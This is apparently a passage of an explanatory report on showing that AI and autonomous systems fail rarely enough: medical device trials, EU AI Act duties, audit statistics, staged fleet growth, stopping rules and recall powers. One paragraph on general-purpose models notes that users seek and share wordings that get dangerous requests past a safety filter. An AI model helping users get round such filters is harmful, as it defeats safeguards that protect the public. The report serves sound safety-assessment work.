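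Suppose that one patient in 10,000 has a form of retinopathy so unusual that the software always misses it. A trial of 819 patients would have an 8 per cent chance of including even one such patient. It would need 30,000 patients to raise that chance to 95 per cent. To show that the software catches at least 95 per cent of such cases, the manufacturer would need to test about 60 of them without a miss, which would require about 600,000 patients.

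Trial designers can recruit more of the patients they are most concerned about. For part of this trial, the manufacturer sought people with high blood sugar, who are more likely to have serious retinopathy, and later corrected the results for this selection, giving a figure of 87.2 per cent. This method works like importance sampling and has the same weakness, since designers can only recruit for conditions they have thought of.

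### Weighing benefit against risk

The FDA concluded that finding retinopathy early could save people's sight, and that this benefit outweighed the harm from missed cases. It reasoned that the disease progresses slowly, so later screenings would give further chances to find it, and that patients should still see an eye specialist as usual.

Repeating the test the next day would add little. When the manufacturer had 24 patients photographed ten times each, the software gave the same result every time for 23 of them. A later screening helps because the disease is more obvious by then, and in the main trial the software detected every patient with more advanced retinopathy. The FDA's argument is therefore sound for ordinary retinopathy, but not for a form that the software cannot detect at any stage. A patient with that form depends on the eye specialist.

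Suppose 1,000 people have retinopathy and specialists find 95 per cent of the cases they see. If only 600 of these people would see a specialist without the software, specialists would find 570 cases, while screening everyone with the software would find about 874. But if 950 would see a specialist anyway, specialists would find about 902, and replacing them with the software would mean finding fewer cases.

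The 87.4 per cent is an average that weights each form by how common it is, so the FDA could weigh total benefit against total harm without examining each form. A form that affects one patient in 10,000 can add at most one missed case per 10,000 patients, which will hardly change the balance even if the negative result seriously harms that patient.

### Excluding cancers that nobody has tested

DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised in January 2024, shines light on a suspicious patch of skin to help doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to investigate. Its manufacturer tested it on the three common skin cancers but not on rare ones. According to the decision summary in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, doctors should therefore not use it on a lesion that suggests any other cancer.

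The exclusion limits the claim to what the evidence supports, but it relies on the doctor to recognise the excluded cases. Merkel cell carcinoma, which is rare and aggressive, can look like a common basal cell carcinoma, and a doctor who could reliably tell them apart would need the device less.

The main trial covered 1,579 lesions in 1,005 patients. The device flagged 214 of the 224 cancers and severely abnormal moles, or 95.5 per cent. It flagged only 24 of the 29 melanomas, the most dangerous of the three cancers. Melanomas made up 13 per cent of the lesions it should have flagged and half of the ten it missed. It also flagged about four in five harmless lesions, which the FDA accepted because missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary referral. In a separate study, doctors referred 69 per cent of melanomas on their own and 75 per cent after seeing the device's result.

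The trial enrolled patients from the age of 22, but the FDA authorised the device only for those aged 40 and over. Among the younger patients, the device caught five of seven melanomas and severely abnormal moles. Excluding these patients raises the share of such lesions it caught from 87.5 to 90.2 per cent. The age limit is sensible, but if someone chose it after seeing the results, the higher figure slightly overstates how well the device detects these lesions.

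Evidence was also thin for patients with darker skin, in whom melanoma is less common. In the trial, the device caught 10 of the 12 melanomas or severely abnormal moles in this group, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 52 to 98 per cent. An FDA advisory panel had agreed that manufacturers should study all skin types, but that the agency could let some devices on the market for the groups already tested. Practical Dermatology's *FDA Gives Nod to Marketing DermaSensor for Skin Lesion Evaluation* reports that the FDA authorised DermaSensor for all skin types, required further testing after approval, and told doctors to rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer darker-skinned patients with suspicious pigmented lesions.

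The FDA has since issued an order on this type of device. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Downgrades Skin Cancer Gadgets to Speed Up Doctor Tools*, labels must give sensitivity with confidence intervals, describe the patients whose data were used to develop the algorithm, and state the limits of its performance. The corresponding rule for retinal software also requires sensitivity figures with confidence intervals and a plan for handling later changes to the device, but it sets no minimum sensitivity.

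### What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies most of its safety requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed purposes, such as hiring and biometric identification, and AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mainly to their own laws.

Articles 9 and 15 contain the duties that matter most for rare failures. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must:

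1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse
2. remove or reduce them through design, then add safeguards, information and training
3. test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance
4. judge that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, is acceptable
5. state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults

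None of these steps has a fixed numerical threshold. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider chooses the thresholds. For most of the listed purposes, the provider also checks its own compliance. Two companies could sell software for the same task, one with a limit of one error in 100 and the other with a limit of one in 1,000, and each could argue that its limit was appropriate.

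Declared accuracy is an average, so it reveals little about a rare condition. The duty to judge each hazard separately is more useful, because a provider that knows about the condition cannot hide it in the average. But this duty covers only hazards that somebody has identified or could reasonably have foreseen.

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised a draft of the Act for demanding extensive documentation without setting any testable level of quality. They also called the phrase "sufficiently representative", which is still in the Act, meaningless for test data unless the data is a random sample from a well-defined source, drawn after training has finished.

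The Act reasonably leaves the acceptable error rate to the provider, because no single rate could suit both exam marking and cancer screening. It is more open to criticism for requiring providers to choose thresholds without specifying how to derive them from the risk or how many tests are needed to show that a system meets them.

### New dates and unfinished standards

Technical standards should supply some of that method. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them at the Commission's request. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

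The work has taken longer than planned. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025, but the set of standards was still incomplete when legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules. They wanted the standards in place first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by late July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, which are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

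### The Austrian audit catalogue

TÜV Austria, a testing and inspection company, has been developing a more demanding approach with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presented the first version of their audit catalogue, and a joint venture called TRUSTIFAI has helped to offer the audits since 2023. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, describe the current version, which rests on three requirements:

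1. The developer defines the application domain statistically. This means describing the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs, and a procedure that an outsider could follow to draw random cases.
2. The developer sets minimum performance requirements based on the risks, such as a correct decision in at least 99 per cent of cases.
3. Testers draw independent cases from the domain and check statistically whether the system meets each minimum.

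The procedure for drawing cases matters because the score depends on the mix of cases, as in the earlier example of a network that recognises cats better than dogs.

Whether software passes also depends on the number of test cases. Suppose the minimum score is 90 per cent and the software gets 94 of 100 cases right. Software just below the minimum would do at least that well about 12 per cent of the time, which is above the audit's usual 5 per cent limit, so the software fails. If it gets 188 of 200 right, the score is the same, but the chance falls to 3 per cent and the software passes.

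IDx-DR met the FDA's threshold but would have failed this test if the minimum had been 85 per cent. Its 173 correct results in 198 patients with the disease would support a minimum of about 82 per cent. To support 85 per cent with the same proportion correct, the trial would have needed about 600 such patients.

The test cases must also be new to the system. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector whose developers had 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and divided the images at random between training and validation. Many patients had images in both groups, so the software could score well partly by recognising the patient. When the researchers kept each patient's images in one group, its performance dropped. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets because details of a set that every developer must pass will eventually leak into training.

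### What a certificate leaves open

Such a certificate shows, with a known chance of error, that one version of a system had at least the stated average performance in the stated domain. That is much more than the AI Act requires. Random sampling can also include conditions that nobody listed.

The audit sample is usually far too small to reveal a rare fault. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 99 per cent and the system must get all 300 sampled cases right. A system that errs once in 1,000 cases would pass 74 per cent of the time. If it also failed in every case of a one-in-10,000 condition, it would still pass 72 per cent of the time, so the audit would barely distinguish the two systems.

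If somebody has named the condition, the auditor can set a minimum for it and test it on a separate sample. Schweighofer and colleagues make each test stricter when there are several, because every extra test adds another chance of a false pass. With 20 tests, this correction roughly doubles the failure-free sample that each one needs. An auditor who refuses the certificate whenever any test fails could skip the correction, because a system that falls below one minimum would still have to pass the test for that minimum.

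The catalogue requires developers to define scenarios for inputs outside the domain, sample cases from each and measure how often the system recognises them as abnormal. This tests a runtime monitor well, but only for the scenarios on the list. The auditors have also seen developers find systematic weaknesses in edge cases and ignore them because the overall score looked good enough.

Outsiders can check the principles more easily than the audits. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot apply it directly. Schweighofer and colleagues say their certificate is not the conformity assessment the AI Act requires, though they expect their approach to meet the coming standards.

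### Accepting risk from general-purpose models

The Austrian method needs a domain from which testers can draw cases. A general-purpose language model has no such domain, because people use it for everything from recipes to computer code and their requests keep changing. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or society that could spread through the many products that rely on these models.

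Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out one way to comply. The code is voluntary. Under its fourth commitment, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, developers specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, determine whether the model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead. In practice this involves four steps:

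1. For each risk, define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, such as how far it could help a novice make a biological weapon. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level.
2. Explain why the risk is acceptable at each tier, and with which safeguards.
3. Test the model and compare it with the tiers, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for changes after release.
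4. Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise add safeguards, or restrict, delay or withdraw the model.

The code does not set an acceptable level of risk. Like the provider of a high-risk system, the developer sets its own criteria and has to justify them. The tiers also measure ability, not how often harm occurs, so a developer can complete every step without estimating a failure rate.

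### Arguing acceptability without a failure rate

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that developers could use in a safety case for advanced AI. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause the harm. If true, this covers every request, including those nobody thought to test, so the developer doesn't need to list the conditions of use.

Failed attempts alone are weak evidence that a model cannot do a dangerous task. If it fails 100 times out of 100, its chance of success could still be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 people making one attempt each would succeed about 300 times. Developers can strengthen the argument that the model is incapable by testing easier tasks that the dangerous one depends on. A model that cannot name the right laboratory equipment is unlikely to guide someone through the whole procedure. Developers also need to show that the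 testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

As models become more capable, developers have to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm, and edge cases matter again. If a filter stops 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests in tests, and users make a million such requests a year, about 1,000 would get through. The real number could be much higher, because people who want dangerous answers will look for wordings that work and share them. Forecasts from a sample of queries, such as those of Jones and colleagues, don't account for users adapting in this way.

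A developer can also compare a new model with one already in use. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a template safety framework, based mainly on the code, that has a section on "similarly safe or safer models". Comparing models is easier than proving safety from scratch, but it carries over any mistake in the original decision. Small differences can also add up. If each of the next five models carried 20 per cent more risk than the one before, and the developer judged each one similar enough, the fifth would carry about two and a half times the risk of the model it first assessed.

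## Limiting use and monitoring after approval

An approved system may turn out to fail far more often than the evidence suggested. Conditions on the approval can limit the harm by restricting where the system runs and how many copies are in use, requiring a human fallback, and setting a point at which the system must stop.

### Planning for a wrong estimate

Suppose an assessor has confidence *p* that a system fails on no more than a fraction *q* of demands. If that estimate is wrong, the assessor believes the fraction is at most *Q*. The chance of a failure on the next demand is then at most

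*pq* + (1 − *p*)*Q*

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who is 99 per cent sure of a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ and thinks it could be as high as 10⁻³ if that is wrong. The resulting upper bound on the failure rate is about 10⁻⁵, or 10,000 times the approved figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt, so lowering the 10⁻⁹ figure would not help. Accident-free operation lowers the bound, but slowly. If the assessor is 80 per cent sure of one failure in 100,000 demands and can't rule out anything worse, it takes 1,000 demands without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

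The assessor can also try to lower *Q*. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) recommends "backup claims", which hold even if the main claim is false. Suppose that 90 per cent of new airliner types crash at most once in 10 million flights, and the rest crash once in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces a crash risk of about one in 1,000 per flight. If a separate argument showed that even the rest crash at most once in 10,000 flights, the risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

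Restrictions on use can support a safety claim. A shuttle that never exceeds 20 km/h is less likely to kill a person it hits, and a car that runs only by day will not meet unlit pedestrians at night. A human fallback helps if the person has time to act. A car at 50 km/h travels about 70 metres in the five seconds a remote operator might need to understand a scene, so remote help is more useful for a stationary car than for one about to crash.

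A company can start on its safest routes, but the results may not apply to harder ones. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reports that a method that chose routes this way carried less risk than random selection. It also warns that a company could stop too early, after showing good performance only on the safe routes.

### Growing a fleet in stages

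After *t*₀ hours without a failure, an assessor who started from ignorance can use the survival formula given earlier. The chance of at least one failure in a further *t* hours is *t*/(*t*₀ + *t*):

| Further operation | Chance of a first failure |
|---|---|
| A tenth of *t*₀ | 9% |
| Half of *t*₀ | 33% |
| *t*₀ | 50% |
| Nine times *t*₀ | 90% |

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) discusses another common starting point, Jeffreys' prior, which favours failure rates near zero. Under this prior, the chance of a failure is 5 per cent over a further tenth of *t*₀ and 29 per cent over a further *t*₀.

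Suppose a regulator wants each stage to carry no more than a 9 per cent chance of a first failure. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the next stage can last 1,000 hours and the one after that 1,100. The fleet would need 73 stages to reach 10 million hours, and its chance of doing so without a failure would be one in 1,000, however small the stages were.

Expanding a fleet in small steps limits how much harm a fault can do before anyone reacts. Suppose a fault injures someone once in 100,000 hours, each car runs for ten hours a day, and it takes 30 days after the first injury to find the cause and stop the cars. A fleet of 100 cars would cause 0.3 more injuries on average in those 30 days, and a fleet of 10,000 would cause 30.

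A condition for growth should therefore specify hours of operation, not just months, because six months without a failure amounts to about 18,000 hours for ten of these cars and 180,000 for 100. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test driving systems, found that they combine measurements with engineering judgement and have no universal threshold. Depending on the evidence, a system may move to the next stage, operate in a narrower domain, or go back for more testing or redesign.

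### Building confidence from past operation

An assessor who has good evidence from before the launch can allow faster growth in use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, start with the assessor's confidence that the system has no fault capable of causing a mishap. For the case where it has one, they assume the failure rate that makes the prediction worst. They then calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that the system has a chosen probability of completing without a mishap.

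Suppose the assessor starts out 82 per cent sure that the system has no such fault. The worst case for predicting another period as long as the first is a fault that the system has a 47.5 per cent chance of surviving in each period. After one clean period, confidence that there is no fault rises to

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.18 × 0.475) = 90.6 per cent

The chance that the next period will also be clean is 0.906 + 0.094 × 0.475, or 95 per cent. The table shows the starting confidence needed for other horizons:

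| Further operation, compared with the past | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| Five times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| Ten times | 86% | 93% | 99% |

An assessor who starts at 92 per cent can therefore allow five times as much further operation as has already been completed without a failure. For a fleet of constant size, one year without a failure supports another five. If the fleet has been growing by the same number of vehicles each month, it supports only about another year and a half, because the larger fleet uses up the permitted operation sooner.

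A sudden expansion of the fleet shortens the horizon. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which would support ten more years of operation for those five. If the company then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues apply the method only to the early test period. In their example, a decision maker is 80 per cent confident that a car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90 per cent chance of a test period without accidents. The fleet can then do three times as much driving as it has already done. If one car runs in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months. It can therefore drive another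 39, which is just over four more months for the nine cars.

Like the zero-failure bound, the method works only if the vehicle and its use stay the same and past trips represent future ones. One mishap removes all the confidence, because it proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think the method could cover the whole life of a simple machine in a controlled place, such as a self-driving truck in a mine. They do not expect strong confidence that a car built on machine learning has no dangerous faults.

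Philip Koopman objects in *SCSC Talk* (2022) that arguing from accident-free testing exposes road users to undue risk, even when the argument includes a belief that the system is "probably perfect". He would build confidence through the safety case instead. The calculation supports part of his objection, because a 99 per cent chance of completing the same amount of operation again without an accident requires 96 per cent confidence at the start, which an accident-free record cannot provide. The two approaches can still be combined. The safety case can justify the starting confidence, and the calculation can limit how far the fleet grows on that basis.

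### What to count after approval

Waiting for injuries wastes information, because a dangerous fault usually produces other signs first. A monitoring plan can count these signs and record how often each could have appeared:

| Event | Compare with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a traffic rule | Occasions when the rule applied | Passing a stopped school bus |
| Near miss | Encounters of that kind | Stopping half a metre from a cyclist |
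| False assumption in the safety case | Occasions when someone could check it | The car ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit |
| Departure from the operating domain | Hours of driving | Continuing in rain above the permitted intensity |

A false assumption in the safety case needs a response even if nobody was at risk, because other parts of the case may depend on it. Departures from the operating domain should be checked against an independent record, such as weather data, because the car's own log leaves out any departure the car failed to detect.

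The records also need enough detail to distinguish one kind of failure from another. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. In the paper's illustrative log, the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions, two of each kind. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show how often the monitor missed a danger. The paper shows that assessments based on such coarse data can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

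It can be hard to tell which kind of mistake occurred. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers have to use the data from before the braking to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

### A stopping rule for rule breaches

If a regulator checks the figures every week with an ordinary 5 per cent test, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each check. Sequential tests account for the repeated checks, and *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) describes them as common in monitoring drugs and vaccines already on the market.

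Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, give a formula that suits this task. They wanted to detect quickly whether a software change was causing more crash reports or customer calls. Let *N* be the number of events so far and *E* the number expected at the tolerated rate. To test for a rate five times as high, calculate

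score = 5ᴺ × e to the power −4*E*

The score is the probability of the record if the higher failure rate is the true one, divided by its probability if the tolerated rate is. If the true rate is the tolerated one, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often the regulator checks.

Suppose the regulator tolerates one wrong pass per 10,000 stopped school buses. The regulator suspends driving near schools as soon as the score reaches 20, which happens if the breaches arrive this quickly:

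| Total breaches | Suspend if they occur within | Time at 2,000 buses a week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 560 encounters | 2 days |
| 3 | 4,600 | 2.3 weeks |
| 4 | 8,600 | 4.3 weeks |
| 5 | 12,600 | 6.3 weeks |

The citations for Waymo's faulty release suggested about one breach per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, this rule would lead to a suspension after about two weeks on average.

The rule can miss small increases. If the true rate is less than about two and a half times the tolerated one, the score tends to fall over time and may never reach 20. Lindon and Kallus also offer a version that averages over many possible rates and eventually detects any lasting difference. With one setting, this version would typically raise an alarm about a fleet with twice the tolerated rate after about 26 breaches in 130,000 encounters, or 65 school weeks.

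Sequential tests are less useful for shortening the driving needed before approval. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* finds that Wald's test, the best known of them, can require less driving than the zero-failure test at 99 per cent confidence only if the tester accepts at least a 92 per cent chance of rejecting a good system. The advantage of Wald's test is that testing can continue after a failure instead of starting again.

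### Missing reports and near misses

The stopping rule relies on someone reporting every breach. If only one in ten reached the regulator, a fault that caused one breach per 1,200 buses would appear to cause one per 12,000. That is below the tolerated rate, so the rule would probably never trigger a stop.

Reports about medical AI are especially incomplete. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 FDA-cleared devices to 943 reports of malfunctions, injuries or deaths between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 per cent of the reports, which leaves fewer than 20 reports for all the others. Those few devices may simply have had heavy use or manufacturers that were careful to report problems. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the database, because it does not record how often clinics used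 each device.

All 943 reports lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked its date. The FDA's categories also suit broken hardware better than machine-learning software, because a model that gradually gets worse as the mix of patients changes may never have an identifiable "malfunction". For software like IDx-DR, a hospital could learn more by having specialists re-examine a random sample of negative results than by waiting for complaints.

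Near misses are more frequent than accidents, but they do not give a crash rate directly. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how researchers extrapolate from near misses to collisions using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics also used in the language model forecasts. Suppose a vehicle comes within 1.5 seconds of hitting another once every 1,000 miles, within 1.2 seconds once every 10,000 miles, and within 0.9 seconds once every 100,000 miles. If the pattern continues, it will collide with another vehicle about once every 100 million miles.

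The pattern may not continue, particularly for the worst accidents. In the 1930s, the safety researcher Herbert Heinrich proposed that there were 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major one. *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same*, a study of construction accidents, cites very strong evidence that no fixed ratio exists, and explores the idea that severe injuries have different causes from minor ones. A fleet could halve its near misses by leaving larger gaps in traffic and still drag a trapped pedestrian, as the Cruise car did. Near misses therefore help predict crashes with the same cause, but a fall in their total is weak evidence about rare severe accidents.

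### How much evidence survives an update

The safety engineer Les Chambers takes the strictest view. In a mailing-list message titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), he says that changing one line of code or one neural network parameter invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. His example is a single faulty firewall rule that caused a worldwide outage at the internet company Cloudflare in 2019.

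He is right that a small change can have large effects, but discarding all the earlier evidence goes too far if engineers have good reasons to think the new version is no worse. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) studies how to use that evidence in such cases.

Suppose the old version has at most one serious failure per million hours. The assessor is 99 per cent sure that an update is no worse, but thinks that a bad update could fail once in 1,000 hours. The expected rate is then about 11 failures per million hours, ten of which come from the 1 per cent doubt. If the company first runs the update in a few cars for 3,000 hours without a failure, a fault that frequent becomes unlikely. In the worst remaining case, the update fails once in about 3,000 hours, and the expected rate falls to about 2.2 per million.

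Such a trial takes ten days with 30 cars running for ten hours a day. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) points out that repeating full-scale road testing before every update would probably be too expensive. But Koopman objects to relying on phased releases, because the people near the first 30 cars still bear the risk. Simulation and track tests of the changed behaviour should come first, so that the phased release mainly guards against failures those tests missed.

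The FDA lets manufacturers agree some changes in advance. Under a law passed in December 2022, it can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. the method for developing, testing and releasing them, including pass criteria
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks

A change that follows the plan needs no new application. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain its retinal software for a second camera and release the new version only if tests on 600 patients with the disease support a detection rate of at least 85 per cent. The manufacturer then cannot choose the pass mark after seeing the results. But the tests can cover only harms that someone thought of when writing the plan.

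For vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer must return to the authority, which can extend the approval or ask for more tests. This leaves the first assessment to the manufacturer, but a change can affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it, as with Waymo's school-bus fault. NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, and it does not approve updates either.

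### Powers to recall, suspend or withdraw

Authorities have different legal powers once a system is in use:

| Authority | What it can do | What allows it to act |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Order a recall | A defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspend or revoke a driverless permit, at once if necessary | An unreasonable risk to the public |
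| National vehicle authorities in the EU | Require repairs, restrict or ban sales, or order a recall | A serious risk or a breach of the rules |
| FAA | Require airlines to inspect or modify aircraft, or ground them | An unsafe condition likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type |
| FDA | Order a company to stop distributing a device, then recall it | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
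| National authorities under the EU AI Act | Require correction, withdrawal or recall | A risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system complies with the Act |

None of these laws sets a failure rate at which the authority must act. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves. A US carmaker must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, so the deadline does little to hurry a company that is slow to decide.

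A software recall may be an update sent to cars that keep driving, while a suspension removes the risk before anyone has found the cause. An assessor can make a quick suspension easier by writing the trigger into the approval. For example, if the approval requires the company to avoid school routes once the score reaches 20, nobody has to argue about whether five breaches are "unreasonable" while the cars continue to operate. The restriction can also cover only the affected condition, so the rest of the service can continue.

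All these powers depend on the authority finding out about a problem. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion piece from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), argues that Europe has no central body comparable to NHTSA or the NTSB to monitor and investigate these systems. A fault that causes one incident in each of ten countries may look like bad luck to each national authority and become obvious only when someone combines the reports.

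### Testing on the public

Expanding use in stages reduces the number of people exposed to an unknown fault, but the first people exposed are still test subjects, as Eriksson argues about European vehicle approval. Unlike passengers, pedestrians and cyclists do not choose to be exposed to a driverless car, and they may gain nothing from it.

The usual reply is that delay also kills people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They estimated that acting earlier could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over several decades, partly because the cars would improve with use. But their comparison assumes the cars really are 10 per cent safer, which an assessor would not know at the time, since demonstrating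 even a 20 per cent improvement in the death rate takes about 11 billion miles of driving.

Suppose a new car has an 80 per cent chance of halving the death rate for human driving, which is 1.34 per 100 million miles, and a 20 per cent chance of tripling it. Over 10 billion miles a year, halving the rate would save 67 lives a year, while tripling it would cause 268 more deaths. Weighted by their probabilities, the lives saved and lost are equal, so the expected gain from launching with no way to stop is zero.

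A regulator could instead require a trial of 300 million miles that ends early if there is a sixth death. A good car would pass about 98 per cent of the time and a bad one only about 2 per cent. At 4 million miles a week the trial would take 75 weeks, and if the car is good, that delay would lead to about 95 more deaths. If the car is bad, a full launch would lead to about 70 more deaths than human driving, provided the regulator could stop it three months after the sixth death. Weighted by the chances that the car is good or bad, the trial causes about 76 deaths through delay and prevents about 13, so someone who counted only deaths would launch at once.

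If the regulator needed two years to stop a bad car, the trial would prevent more deaths than it caused. The same would be true if the regulator needed only three months but the car had just a 20 per cent chance of being good. The argument against delaying launch is therefore strongest when there is good evidence before launch and someone can stop the fleet quickly.

Counting deaths also leaves out who bears the risk. In the exchange that Chambers quotes, Strigini raises the ethics of transferring risk between present and future users. A pedestrian killed in the first year does not benefit from the safer cars that come later. Medical trials face the same problem and deal with it partly by asking for consent, but a car company cannot get consent from everyone on a street. The company can adopt other protections from medical trials, such as independent monitors, stopping rules fixed in advance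 and compensation for people who are hurt.

Regulators may find it hard to be open about this. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023), in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk*, ask who would want to defend "gambling with people's lives", and suggest that pretending a verified claim is certain may protect the process from some kinds of corruption. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, prefer openness. They say that if nobody can show that a system meets a strict target before use, society could set a looser target for its early use and treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk. The public would then at least know what risk officials had accepted for them, and could vote against it.
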